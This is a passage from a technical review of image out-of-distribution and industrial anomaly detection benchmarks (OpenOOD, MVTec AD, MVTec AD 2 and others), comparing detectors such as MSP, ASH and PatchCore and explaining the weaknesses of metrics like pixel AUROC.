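| Kind of change | MSP | ViM | Mahalanobis, all layers | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 90.6 | 95.8 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| Adversarial attacks | 58.5 | 56.9 | 85.6 | 82.7 |
| Computer-generated images | 64.8 | 61.0 | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| Severe damage | 78.6 | 79.8 | 95.6 | 92.8 |
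| Several known classes | 71.9 | 68.5 | 26.1 | 73.3 |

ViM was excellent on new classes but barely better than guessing on adversarial attacks. The layer-averaged Mahalanobis distance was good at both, but it scored pictures with several known classes as more familiar than ordinary ones. The ensemble, Guille-Escuret and colleagues' own method, models how eight scores vary together on correctly labelled ImageNet images and flags unusual combinations. It was seldom the best on any kind of change, but its average of 84.4% was almost 7 points higher than any single detector's.

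Guille-Escuret and colleagues also checked whether detectors that are good at flagging altered images are good at catching errors. For attacks and damage, the detectors ranked in much the same order on both tasks, so they suggest that there may be no need to choose between the two goals. This seems to conflict with Averly and Chao's findings because the tests differ. For damaged images, Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared mislabelled damaged images with correctly labelled ordinary ones. They left out damaged images that the classifier got right, so a detector was not penalized for flagging every damaged image. Averly and Chao included those images, which are the ones on which the two goals conflict.

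### Which definition suits which use?

A developer who wants to find new categories, perhaps to collect examples and retrain the classifier, needs a detector that ignores changes in appearance. Otherwise it will flag sketches and blurry photographs of dogs as new categories. ImageNet-OOD and the full-spectrum tests are the most relevant evidence for this use.

If a person reviews every flagged image and the aim is to prevent wrong answers, the model-specific definition fits better. It doesn't matter to the reviewer whether the classifier failed because of a new object or bad lighting. MSP is a strong candidate here, even though newer detectors beat it on many standard tests.

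Flagging any altered image makes sense when nobody has tested the classifier on such images, or when the alteration itself matters. For example, a website that bans computer-generated pictures needs to detect a generated picture of a dog even if the classifier labels it correctly.

Knowing that a classifier is used in medical imaging doesn't determine whether its detector should flag altered images. A cautious system might flag any change, but Yang and colleagues' full-spectrum test for a COVID-19 classifier required the detector to accept chest X-rays from other hospitals and to flag CT scans and X-rays of other body parts. MSP performed badly, with an AUROC of 11.3% on the CT scans. Accepting the other hospitals' X-rays is useful only if the classifier classifies them correctly, which a hospital can check by testing it on labelled images from those hospitals' machines.

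## Did OpenOOD settle which detector is best?

OpenOOD gave researchers a shared set of tests, but no detector is best on all of them. Their ranking changes with the dataset, network and training recipe, and sometimes reverses.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues described the same problem a year before OpenOOD appeared. New detectors were usually reported to beat earlier ones, but each paper had chosen its own dataset pairs. Tajwar and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and compared detectors on 16 pairs, without using any outliers to choose settings. They then repeated the comparison with a tenth of the training images. Besides MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, they tested their own detector, POD. For each class, POD averages the squared distances from an image's features to those of 20 training images. The smallest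 average is the OOD score.

The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs the first detector had a higher AUROC than the second.

| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| POD beats Mahalanobis | 4 | 10 |

With all the training images, the Mahalanobis distance appears to be the best detector, although it does worse than ODIN on four pairs. With a tenth of the images, it does worse than ODIN on 13. The Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix, unlike POD, and Tajwar and colleagues attribute the decline to this matrix because it takes many images to estimate well.

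They also built two small two-dimensional examples, each of which makes a different kind of score fail. In the first, the outliers lie far from both classes and far from the line that divides them. A linear classifier becomes more confident further from the line, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to the dividing line, where the classifier's confidence is low, so MSP reaches 100%. But a few stray points from the known classes lie there too, so the outliers are close to training points and the distance score's AUROC is only 32.5%.

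The win counts are a rough measure, since a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of 20 points. Six of the pairs also use the badly shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files, and ODIN was run without the change it usually makes to the image. But the reversal remained when Tajwar and colleagues tuned both detectors on each test's own outliers. The Mahalanobis distance then beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the training images and on 6 with a tenth of them.

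### What the two versions of OpenOOD fixed

Yang and colleagues released the first version of OpenOOD in 2022. It covered 35 methods and nine benchmarks: four for OOD detection, four with held-out classes and one with industrial defects. Methods tested on the same dataset used the same network design, and those that needed training mostly followed a common schedule. If a method had adjustable settings, Yang and colleagues tried only the five most common values.

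Version 1.5 followed in 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in October 2024. They specified separate outliers for testing, for choosing settings and for training:

| Known classes | Near test outliers | Far test outliers | Validation outliers | Training outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
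| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes | TIN-597 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 OpenImage-O images | None |

Zhang and colleagues also split the known images, reserving 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for validation for CIFAR and 5,000 of 50,000 for ImageNet-1K. The software tries a post-hoc detector's settings on the validation images and uses the one with the highest AUROC for the final test. They also left out the badly shrunken files. Each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the known classes, which keeps the covariate shift small.

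The first version of OpenOOD used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as training outliers, although Tiny ImageNet was also one of its near test sets. Even with this overlap, outlier exposure reached an AUROC of only 76.4% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% for MSP, and its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was just 51.4%. Yang and colleagues point out that Tiny ImageNet isn't purely out-of-distribution for CIFAR and that nobody had tuned these methods for it. They concluded that extra data "seems not necessary". Version 1.5 used TIN-597 as the training outliers, and outlier exposure then had the best near-outlier results of any method on both CIFAR datasets, so the earlier conclusion depended heavily on the choice of training outliers.

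Changing the test outliers can matter just as much. In the first version, the nearest-neighbour distance had the best near-outlier AUROC of any method on ImageNet-1K, 80.8%, against 69.3% for MSP. In version 1.5, it had 71.1% and MSP had 76.0%. Both versions used a ResNet-50, but the first version's near group included ImageNet-O, which contains only images that MSP had failed to detect as outliers. It also included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, which are in the far group in version 1.5. Bug fixes between the versions may also have contributed to the change.

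### Which detector wins where?

Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods. The table gives average AUROC in percent for eight of the 20 post-hoc detectors. Temperature scaling is MSP with the logits divided by a constant. The relative Mahalanobis distance also accounts for an image's distance from the training data as a whole.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, far |
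|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 90.73 | 85.23 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.09 | 83.69 | 77.14 | 90.97 | 87.56 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 82.57 | 76.99 | 92.20 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 81.57 | 71.10 | 92.96 | 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 78.68 | 72.08 | 93.48 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 81.87 | 77.38 | 90.42 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 82.38 | 78.17 | 78.49 | 95.74 |
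| GradNorm | 54.90 | 72.75 | 72.96 | 57.55 | 90.25 |

On near outliers, the nearest-neighbour distance ranks first of 20 detectors for CIFAR-10 but 15th of 19 for ImageNet-1K. ASH moves from 16th to first, while MSP ranks fifth for CIFAR-10 and seventh for ImageNet-1K. A researcher who tested only on CIFAR-10 would therefore reject the detector that does best on ImageNet-1K.

Each detector has eight averages, one for near-OOD and one for far-OOD data on each of four datasets. Only temperature scaling beats MSP on all eight, and every other post-hoc detector does worse than MSP on at least one. Temperature scaling's lead ranges from 0.06 to 2.33 points, and on CIFAR-10 it is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs.

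Detectors have also improved more on far outliers than on near ones. On ImageNet-1K, ASH is 10.5 points ahead of MSP on far outliers but only 2.2 points ahead on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors with far outliers.

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. ASH leads ReAct by 0.8 points on near outliers for ImageNet-1K, where each result comes from a single network. Across three training runs on ImageNet-200, ReAct's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.98 points. Even three runs don't capture all the variation, because they all use the same split into training, validation and test images.

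Methods that change how the classifier is trained do best on small images. On near outliers for CIFAR-10, RotPred, which adds rotation prediction to ordinary training, scored 92.7%, and LogitNorm, which trains on logits scaled to a fixed length, scored 92.3%. On ImageNet-1K they scored 76.5% and 74.6%, both below ASH. Zhang and colleagues think such methods might need larger networks or longer training on ImageNet-1K.

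A detector's rank does not reflect its running time. Zhang and colleagues also timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that some, including RotPred and the nearest-neighbour distance, could take orders of magnitude longer than MSP.

### Does data augmentation help?

Data augmentation trains a classifier on altered copies of the training images, usually to make it more accurate or robust. Yang and colleagues called it the most effective type of method in the first version of OpenOOD. Zhang and colleagues also found that it helped, especially when combined with a strong post-hoc detector. The table gives near-outlier AUROC in percent for three of the six kinds of augmentation they tried. RegMixup adds blends of two images to the training data, and StyleAugment changes the images' artistic style.

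| Training | MSP, ImageNet-200 | ASH, ImageNet-200 | MSP, ImageNet-1K | ASH, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.34 | 82.38 | 76.02 | 78.17 |
| AugMix | 83.49 | 82.87 | 77.49 | 82.16 |
| RegMixup | 84.13 | 79.38 | 77.04 | 78.45 |
| StyleAugment | 80.99 | 80.65 | 75.78 | 78.21 |

AugMix with ASH was the best combination in the study for near outliers on ImageNet-1K. All six augmentations raised ASH's AUROC there, but five of the six lowered it on ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes a network rely on features connected with an object's class instead of accidental patterns, which outliers may share. That could explain the ImageNet-1K results, but not why RegMixup raised MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-200 and lowered ASH's by 3 points.

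### One network design, 56 training recipes

Leaderboards usually test each post-hoc detector on one standard network, but developers train their networks in many ways. To measure how much this matters, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. The recipes included augmentation, longer and more elaborate schedules, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. The outliers were OpenOOD's near and far sets for ImageNet, two "extreme" sets (handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing) and NINCO's artificial images.

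They then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The type of outlier accounted for 34%. The pairing of detector and network accounted for the next largest share, 21%, meaning that a detector did better or worse on a particular network than the averages for the two would predict. The detector alone and the network alone each explained far less. Without the near outliers, which are hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

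ASH, ReAct and SCALE did best or nearly best on the ordinary ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. SCALE is a version of ASH that scales the activations without deleting any. Other training recipes change the activations these detectors depend on. For example, MixUp and CutMix, which train on blended or patched-together images, compress the features and bring the largest logits of known images and outliers closer together.

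SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21. Gram came second with 6.5, and its rank varied less. Gram's second place is surprising because it came 16th of 19 on near outliers for ImageNet-1K in OpenOOD 1.5. The choice of outliers may be part of the reason, since half of the outlier groups in the new study were extreme or artificial images, and Gram had detected the extreme outliers of ICONIC-444 almost perfectly.

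Krumpl and colleagues also question the idea that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting outliers. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the ordinary network's 76.2%, then declined slightly, with a correlation of −0.08. However, most of the less accurate networks had been trained adversarially, so the rise may be due to that training rather than to accuracy.

Averaged over the networks, MSP's AUROC was 90.7% for separating outliers from correctly classified images, but only 67.7% for separating them from misclassified ones. Gram's was 89.7% for both. But Gram did no better than guessing at telling correctly classified images from misclassified ones, with an AUROC of 50.0% compared with MSP's 84.8%. For the same network, a developer might therefore choose Gram to find new kinds of object but MSP to prevent errors.

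Results also depend on the type of network. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50, did much worse on vision transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. They also tested DINOv2, a transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. With a single classification layer trained on top, it did better than an ordinary ImageNet transformer of the same size in every OOD test. However, as with other pretrained networks, its earlier training may have included objects like those in the outlier sets.

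### Can a network's features show which detector to use?

If the best detector depends on the network, a developer needs a way to choose one before seeing any outliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detector to choose from the network's features. They first used statistical tests on the detectors' ranks to find groups of top detectors that they couldn't reliably tell apart. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best against near outliers, and scores based on feature geometry did best against far ones. On transformers, the leading scores often measured how much of an image's feature vector lay outside the main directions of the training features.

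They then took eight measurements of *neural collapse*, the tendency of a well-trained network to gather each class's features tightly around their average, spread the averages evenly and line them up with the weight vectors. Using one type of convolutional network, VGG-13, they fitted a simple statistical model to predict from these measurements which detectors tend to do well. They used the model to shortlist about 8 of the 22 detectors for each network of another type, ResNet-18.

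Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier judged a shortlist by its regret, the difference in AUGRC between its best detector and the best of all 22. AUGRC reflects the errors a detector misses over a range of thresholds.

| Choice of detector | Regret, near | Regret, mid | Regret, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector, used for every network | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
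| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Comparing the shortlist with a single detector favors the shortlist, because the best of eight has an advantage over one. Random shortlists are a fairer comparison, and the predicted shortlist still beats them. But a developer would still have to pick one detector from the eight, and the measurements don't help with that choice. The method also didn't work on every kind of network. On 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

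### Do the rankings carry over to medical images?

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extended OpenOOD's code to three medical tasks. One classifier distinguishes dividing cells from lookalikes and other tissue on microscope slides. Another identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of people without cognitive decline. The near outliers include other types of cancer, other operations, and brains with tumours or stroke damage.

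The table gives near-outlier AUROC in percent for seven of the 24 detectors, next to the ImageNet-1K results from version 1.5 of OpenOOD. The layer-weighted Mahalanobis detector is the full version by Lee and colleagues.

| Detector | Slides | Surgery | Brain scans | Medical average | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-weighted Mahalanobis | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 | 49.67 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 | 72.08 |
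| Mahalanobis, last layer | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 | 55.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 | 71.10 |
| ReAct | 57.40 | 48.38 | 70.23 | 58.67 | 77.38 |
| ASH | 56.02 | 40.17 | 76.52 | 57.57 | 78.17 |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 | 76.02 |

The detectors rank in almost the reverse of their ImageNet-1K order. ASH, the best post-hoc detector on near outliers for ImageNet-1K, is worse than guessing on the surgery videos, and the detector that ranked last on ImageNet-1K ranks first here. Results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For example, ViM is nearly perfect on brain scans but not much better than guessing on slides.

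MSP fails on the surgery videos because the classifier is often more confident about unfamiliar instruments than about known ones. Its top probability averages 79% when it labels an image from its own dataset "grasper", but 94% for images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, which it also often labels "grasper". Features may work better than logits here because medical images vary less than ordinary photographs and the classifiers have few classes, which may produce tighter clusters of features. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it.

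The layer-weighted detector's first place needs particular caution. The detector learns its layer weights from example outliers, and this benchmark's validation outliers come from the same datasets as its near test outliers, which can inflate a result. Gutbrod and colleagues also warn that the detector's scores may be misleading, because it seems to depend on covariate shift. It separated the known slides almost perfectly from slides of a different cancer in another species, made with a different scanner at another institution. It did much worse when the cancer was different but the species, scanner and institution were the same. A hospital that used it to find unfamiliar cancers could therefore miss those on slides scanned with its own equipment.

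## How are one-class and industrial-defect detectors tested?

A one-class detector trains only on normal images and has to flag anything that departs from them. A screw factory, for example, has many photographs of good screws but few of damaged ones, and its engineers can't list every fault that might occur. It may also have no classifier trained on several labelled classes, which is where OpenOOD's main tests start.

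Some researchers test these detectors by relabelling an ordinary dataset, so that airplanes, for example, count as normal and all other objects as anomalies. Others use photographs of manufactured products with and without defects. Good results on relabelled datasets turned out to be weak evidence that a detector can find defects.

### One class against the other nine

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced a detector called Deep SVDD. They train a network to place the features of all normal images close to a fixed point $c$:

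$$\min_\phi \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2$$

The anomaly score of a new image is its squared distance from a point $c$ in the network's output space. The network could minimise its training loss by mapping every image to $c$, which would make the score useless. To prevent this, $c$ is chosen before training and the constant terms are removed from the network's layers.

Their CIFAR-10 test became a standard protocol:

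1. Choose one class as normal, such as airplane, and train only on its 5,000 training images.
2. Score all 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show airplanes and 9,000 show the other nine classes.
3. Calculate the AUROC for separating the two groups.
4. Repeat with each of the other classes as the normal one, and average the ten results.

Deep SVDD's AUROC ranged from 50.8% for birds to 75.9% for ships and averaged 64.8%. Kernel density estimation, a much older method that measures how densely the training images cluster around a new one, averaged 64.9% using compressed pixel values. On MNIST digits, Deep SVDD scored 94.8% and kernel density estimation scored 86.9%.

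Ruff and colleagues noticed that the older method did best on classes whose pictures share a layout or colour. Most truck pictures, for instance, have a street below and sky above, so a detector can score well on trucks by recognising street scenes.

### What the one-class test misses

Without class labels, researchers can't use MSP or any other score based on a classifier's logits, and they have no classification accuracy to maintain. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that researchers can still run an ordinary OOD test on a one-class detector by pooling all the known classes as "normal". One-class detectors typically do worse on these tests than detectors that use the labels.

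Most of the anomalies in the one-class test are easy for a person to recognise. When trucks are the normal class, for example, only automobiles look much like them. A detector that does no better than chance at separating trucks from automobiles (an AUROC of 50%), but has an AUROC of 99% against each of the other eight classes, would still have an overall AUROC of (8 × 99 + 50)/9, or 93.6%.

The normal images are also unusually uniform, because they all come from one class. Researchers can instead treat nine classes as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, as in the held-out-class tests described earlier. Liznerski and colleagues found this version somewhat harder.

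### How a few random photographs solved it

When there is only one normal class, outlier exposure means training an ordinary two-class classifier to separate the normal images from a collection of random ones. The classifier's output is the anomaly score.

In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier needed very few random images in training to match or beat the best detectors. With 64 random images, it beat all earlier detectors on a one-class test with 30 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, it needed 128 to compete with the best detectors trained only on normal images. Liznerski and colleagues later reported that about 256 were needed to beat the best ImageNet result, probably because that result had risen from 85.7% to 91.6% in the meantime.

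The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, from Liznerski and colleagues. The two-class classifier used the full auxiliary collections. CLIP was not trained on these datasets, but it was given the name of the normal class. When the normal class was "ship", for example, it compared each image with "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something".

| Test | Deep SVDD | CSI | Two-class classifier with random images | CLIP |
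|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 98.5 |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 61.1 | 91.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| Bird species | 59.0 | not tested | 84.1 | 97.1 |
| Textures | 56.8 | not tested | 73.3 | 90.2 |
| MNIST | 97.6 | not tested | 98.4 | 59.0 |

Like the pretrained networks discussed earlier, CLIP had probably seen many of the anomalous objects in training. Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that CLIP's average performance barely changed when its developers removed test images that overlapped with the training data. But CLIP could still have learned from other pictures of the same kinds of objects, such as ships and frogs.

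80 Million Tiny Images, the auxiliary collection for CIFAR-10, probably contains images of CIFAR-10's classes. This overlap can't explain much of the result with 128 random images, since only a few of them are likely to show any of the nine anomalous classes.

Ruff and colleagues instead suggest that each photograph provides many examples of abnormality, from fine textures to large shapes. To test this, they removed fine detail from the 64 auxiliary images in the ImageNet test by blurring them, and AUROC fell quickly. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because blurring also lets the classifier separate the training groups by sharpness, which doesn't help it detect anomalies in sharp photographs.

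Even one auxiliary image can help, but the result depends heavily on which image is used. Liznerski and colleagues searched for the best and worst single images for ten ImageNet classes, and the two-class classifier averaged 75.5% with the best and 26.3% with the worst. They used test results to guide the search, so a developer couldn't expect to find the best image in advance.

With fewer than about 32 auxiliary images, combining the two approaches usually worked better. The combined method trained a network to keep normal images close to a point and push the auxiliary images away from it. With more images, the ordinary classifier did as well or slightly better on natural photographs. Ruff and colleagues concluded that it might be time to move to harder benchmarks, such as MVTec AD.

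### Defects instead of different objects

Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) objected in *MVTec AD* that anomalies in relabelled datasets differ too much from the normal images. They wanted to test whether a detector could find a small flaw in an otherwise normal object. ICONIC-444 also uses industrial photographs, but its outliers are different objects rather than damaged ones.

MVTec AD has 5,354 photographs in 15 categories. Five are textures, such as carpet and leather, and ten are objects, such as bottles, screws and hazelnuts. Researchers train a detector on each category's normal images, 3,629 in all. The test set has 467 normal images and 1,258 with defects.

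There are 73 types of defect, including scratches, dents, contamination and missing parts. Bergmann and colleagues made the defects by hand to imitate real ones, then marked every defective pixel. The dataset therefore supports two kinds of test:

- **Image level:** does the detector give defective products higher scores than good ones?
- **Pixel level:** does it give higher scores to the defective parts of an image than to the normal parts?

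Using random photographs as auxiliary data helped little here. With ImageNet-22K, Liznerski and colleagues got an image-level AUROC of 66% from the two-class classifier and about 70% from the combined approach. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal images, had reached about 99%.

A classifier trained to separate trucks from random web photographs can also flag frogs, because frogs and web photographs both differ from trucks in many ways. But a scratched screw looks far more like a good screw than like any web photograph, so a classifier can separate screws from web photographs perfectly without learning anything about scratches.

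Auxiliary outliers can still help if they resemble defects. Liznerski and colleagues note that several successful detectors on MVTec AD train on artificial flaws. Others, including PatchCore, use features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. So relabelled datasets mostly test whether a detector can tell one kind of object from another, while MVTec AD tests whether it can detect a local change in a familiar object.

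### Why pixel AUROC can hide missed defects

Pixel-level AUROC treats every pixel in the test images as a separate example, so a large defect counts for more than a small one.

Suppose ten images of a million pixels each contain 21 defects: one stain of 98,000 pixels and 20 scratches of 100 pixels. A detector scores every pixel of the stain above all normal pixels, but it scores the scratches like normal surface. Its AUROC is 100% for the stain's pixels and about 50% for the scratches' pixels. The scratches make up only 2% of the defective pixels, so the overall figure is

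$$0.98 \times 100\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 99\%$$

The detector has missed 20 of the 21 defects.

**Per-region overlap** gives every defect the same weight. If $C_k$ is the set of pixels in defect $k$, and $P$ is the set of pixels the detector flags, then

$$\text{PRO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{|P\cap C_k|}{|C_k|}$$

With a threshold just above the highest normal score, the overlap is 1 for the stain and 0 for each scratch, so the average is 1/21, or 4.8%. Because this average depends on the threshold, many researchers report AU-PRO, which averages the overlap over a range of thresholds, usually only those that flag few normal pixels.

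Pixel AUROC can also be high when the detector flags far too many normal pixels. Suppose there are 100,000 defective pixels and 9.9 million normal ones, and every defective pixel scores higher than 98% of the normal pixels but lower than the other 2%. The AUROC is 98%, but to mark the defects the detector must also flag 198,000 normal pixels, about twice the number of defective ones.

SimpleNet, a real detector, has a similar gap between its scores on MVTec AD. *A Comprehensive Library* (2025) reports a pixel AUROC of 96.8%, an AU-PRO of 86.9% and a pixel-level average precision (a form of AUPR) of only 48.8%.

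Bergmann and colleagues found a more extreme case with one of their detectors, which compresses an image, reconstructs it and compares the result with the original. On hazelnuts, it had a pixel AUROC of 97%, but its per-region overlap rounded to zero and it classified only 7% of the defective hazelnuts correctly.

They attribute such results to the threshold, which they had set using only normal images, raising it until the largest flagged patch was smaller than a chosen minimum area. Defective pixels scored higher than most normal ones, but almost none reached the threshold. A factory with no examples of defects would face the same difficulty.

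### How MVTec AD became too easy

In 2019, none of the detectors that Bergmann and colleagues tested did well on every category. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2025) reports an image-level AUROC of 99.8% for a student-teacher detector, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's features on normal images, and large differences between the two mark anomalies.

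Differences between scores this high mean little. The toothbrush category, for example, has only 12 normal test images and 30 defective ones. If a detector gave one normal toothbrush a higher score than every defective one, its AUROC for that category would fall by 1/12, or 8.3 points. The average over 15 categories would fall by 0.56 points, which is most of the gap between PatchCore and the best reported result.

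Pixel-level scores are now also close together. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) report in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* that the leading models often differ by less than one point of AU-PRO on MVTec AD and on a later dataset, VisA. They argue that such small gaps prevent a meaningful comparison, especially since results vary between training runs.

A high score on MVTec AD also does not guarantee success elsewhere. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) gives examples in which SimpleNet and a newer detector, GLASS, locate defects very well on MVTec AD but fail on images from real production. The examples were selected, so they show that these failures occur but not how often.

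### What the newer datasets changed

| Dataset | Images | Categories | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisA (2022) | 10,821 | 12 | Complex objects, and several objects in one image |
| MVTec LOCO AD (2022) | 3,644 | 5 | Errors in how parts are combined |
| Real-IAD (2024) | About 150,000 | 30 | Much larger, with several views of each object |
| MVTec AD 2 (2025) | Over 8,000 | 8 | Difficult materials, changed lighting and hidden test labels |

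*ISP-AD* (2025) cites the printed circuit boards in VisA as an example of that dataset's more complex structures. *MambaADv2* (2026) reports that Real-IAD has 51,329 images of defects. That is about 40 times as many as MVTec AD has, so a single unusual image affects results on Real-IAD much less.

**MVTec LOCO AD** adds logical anomalies, which *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) describes as violations of a rule, such as a missing or misplaced object, rather than physical damage. For example, a bottle of orange juice might have a cherry label. Each part of the image looks normal, so a detector that examines small patches separately may miss the anomaly.

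The VAND 3.0 challenge, a 2025 competition, used this dataset to test detectors that had seen only one to eight normal images per category. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, report the results as F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The winner achieved an F1 of 93.6%, compared with 78.0% for WinCLIP, an earlier detector based on CLIP. Random scores would earn 77.3%, so WinCLIP was barely better than random on this test, while the winner was much better. The random baseline is high because the organisers used the best threshold for each detector, and when most test images are anomalous, flagging all of them already gives a high F1.

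The winning entries relied on large pretrained models, and nobody can check whether those models were trained on images from the dataset. Heckler-Kram and colleagues recommend testing them on a company's private images.

### The best results on MVTec AD 2

MVTec AD 2 was designed to be hard for existing detectors. *SuperAD* (2025), a report on one of the challenge entries, describes vials that refract light, sheet metal with mirror-like reflections, and walnuts that overlap at random. When Heckler-Kram and colleagues introduced the dataset, the best detectors had an average AU-PRO below 60%.

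MVTec, the company behind the dataset, also made it harder to tune a detector on the test images by publishing labels for only some of them. For the rest, researchers must upload their predictions to a server. During the challenge, each account could submit twice a week. This limited tuning but didn't prevent it, because a team could have several accounts.

Entrants had to choose a threshold and mark the defective pixels. The table gives pixel-level F1 in percent on the hidden test images, first under the training lighting and then under a mix of training and changed lighting.

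| Detector | Same lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| ISVL (first place) | 53.8 | 51.4 |
| RoBiS (second place) | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| SuperAD (fourth place) | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The organisers included three earlier detectors, PatchCore, MSFlow and EfficientAD, for comparison. PatchCore's 3.7% is a pixel-level F1 score, so it is not directly comparable with its 99% on MVTec AD, which is an image-level AUROC. AUROC measures only ranking and needs no threshold, whereas F1 also depends on how well the threshold is chosen. SuperAD, which like PatchCore compares patches with a store of normal ones, scored 47.8% using DINOv2 features, so the general approach can still work on this dataset.

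The winners' scores may overstate what a factory could achieve. All the ranked entries processed large images, at least 448 pixels on each side, and none of the teams reported running time or memory use. Some entries used a different network design for each product. Heckler-Kram and colleagues accept this as a practical solution, but those entries don't show that one design works for all products.

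According to *A Survey of Recent Advances in Industrial Anomaly Detection* by Jiang, Hu and Zheng, the usual approach until 2023 was to use a separate detector for each product. Researchers have since turned to pretrained models that can cover many products. *MambaADv2*, for instance, tests its detector in a "multi-class" setting, which in this field means training one model on the normal images of all the products together.

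*MambaADv2* and *SwinAD* (both mid-2026) still test on the older MVTec AD, along with VisA and Real-IAD. The *Visual Anomaly and Novelty Detection 2026 Challenge* (2026) uses MVTec AD 2 for its industrial track and Kaputt 2, a dataset of damaged retail goods, for a new track.

The original *Kaputt* (2025) is difficult because its retail items vary widely in type and position, and a detector may have few undamaged examples of each. Factory cameras, by contrast, usually photograph the same product in much the same way. No anomaly detector or vision-language model tested on it had an AUROC above 56.96%, only slightly better than guessing. Models trained on many labelled examples of damage did much better, although they had trouble with normal designs that look like damage, such as a printed hole.

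## Can these tests show that a classifier recognises the unfamiliar?

A high AUROC shows that a score separated two particular collections of images, but the score may not pick out other unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure the wrong thing for that purpose. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Logit scores, such as MSP, measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to give. Neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution from the training images, so they work only when outliers happen to have unusual features or uncertain labels.

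### Familiar features and confident labels

To show how a feature score fails, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of the test images correctly. They then gave it images of dogs as outliers. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs in training, and the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

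Logit scores have the same problem, because the network calculates the logits from the features. They can also fail when a known image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, such as a desk with a keyboard on it, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with the outliers in ImageNet-OOD. Logit scores separated the two groups with AUROCs of only about 60%, so they often ranked an ambiguous known image as more unusual than an image from a new class.

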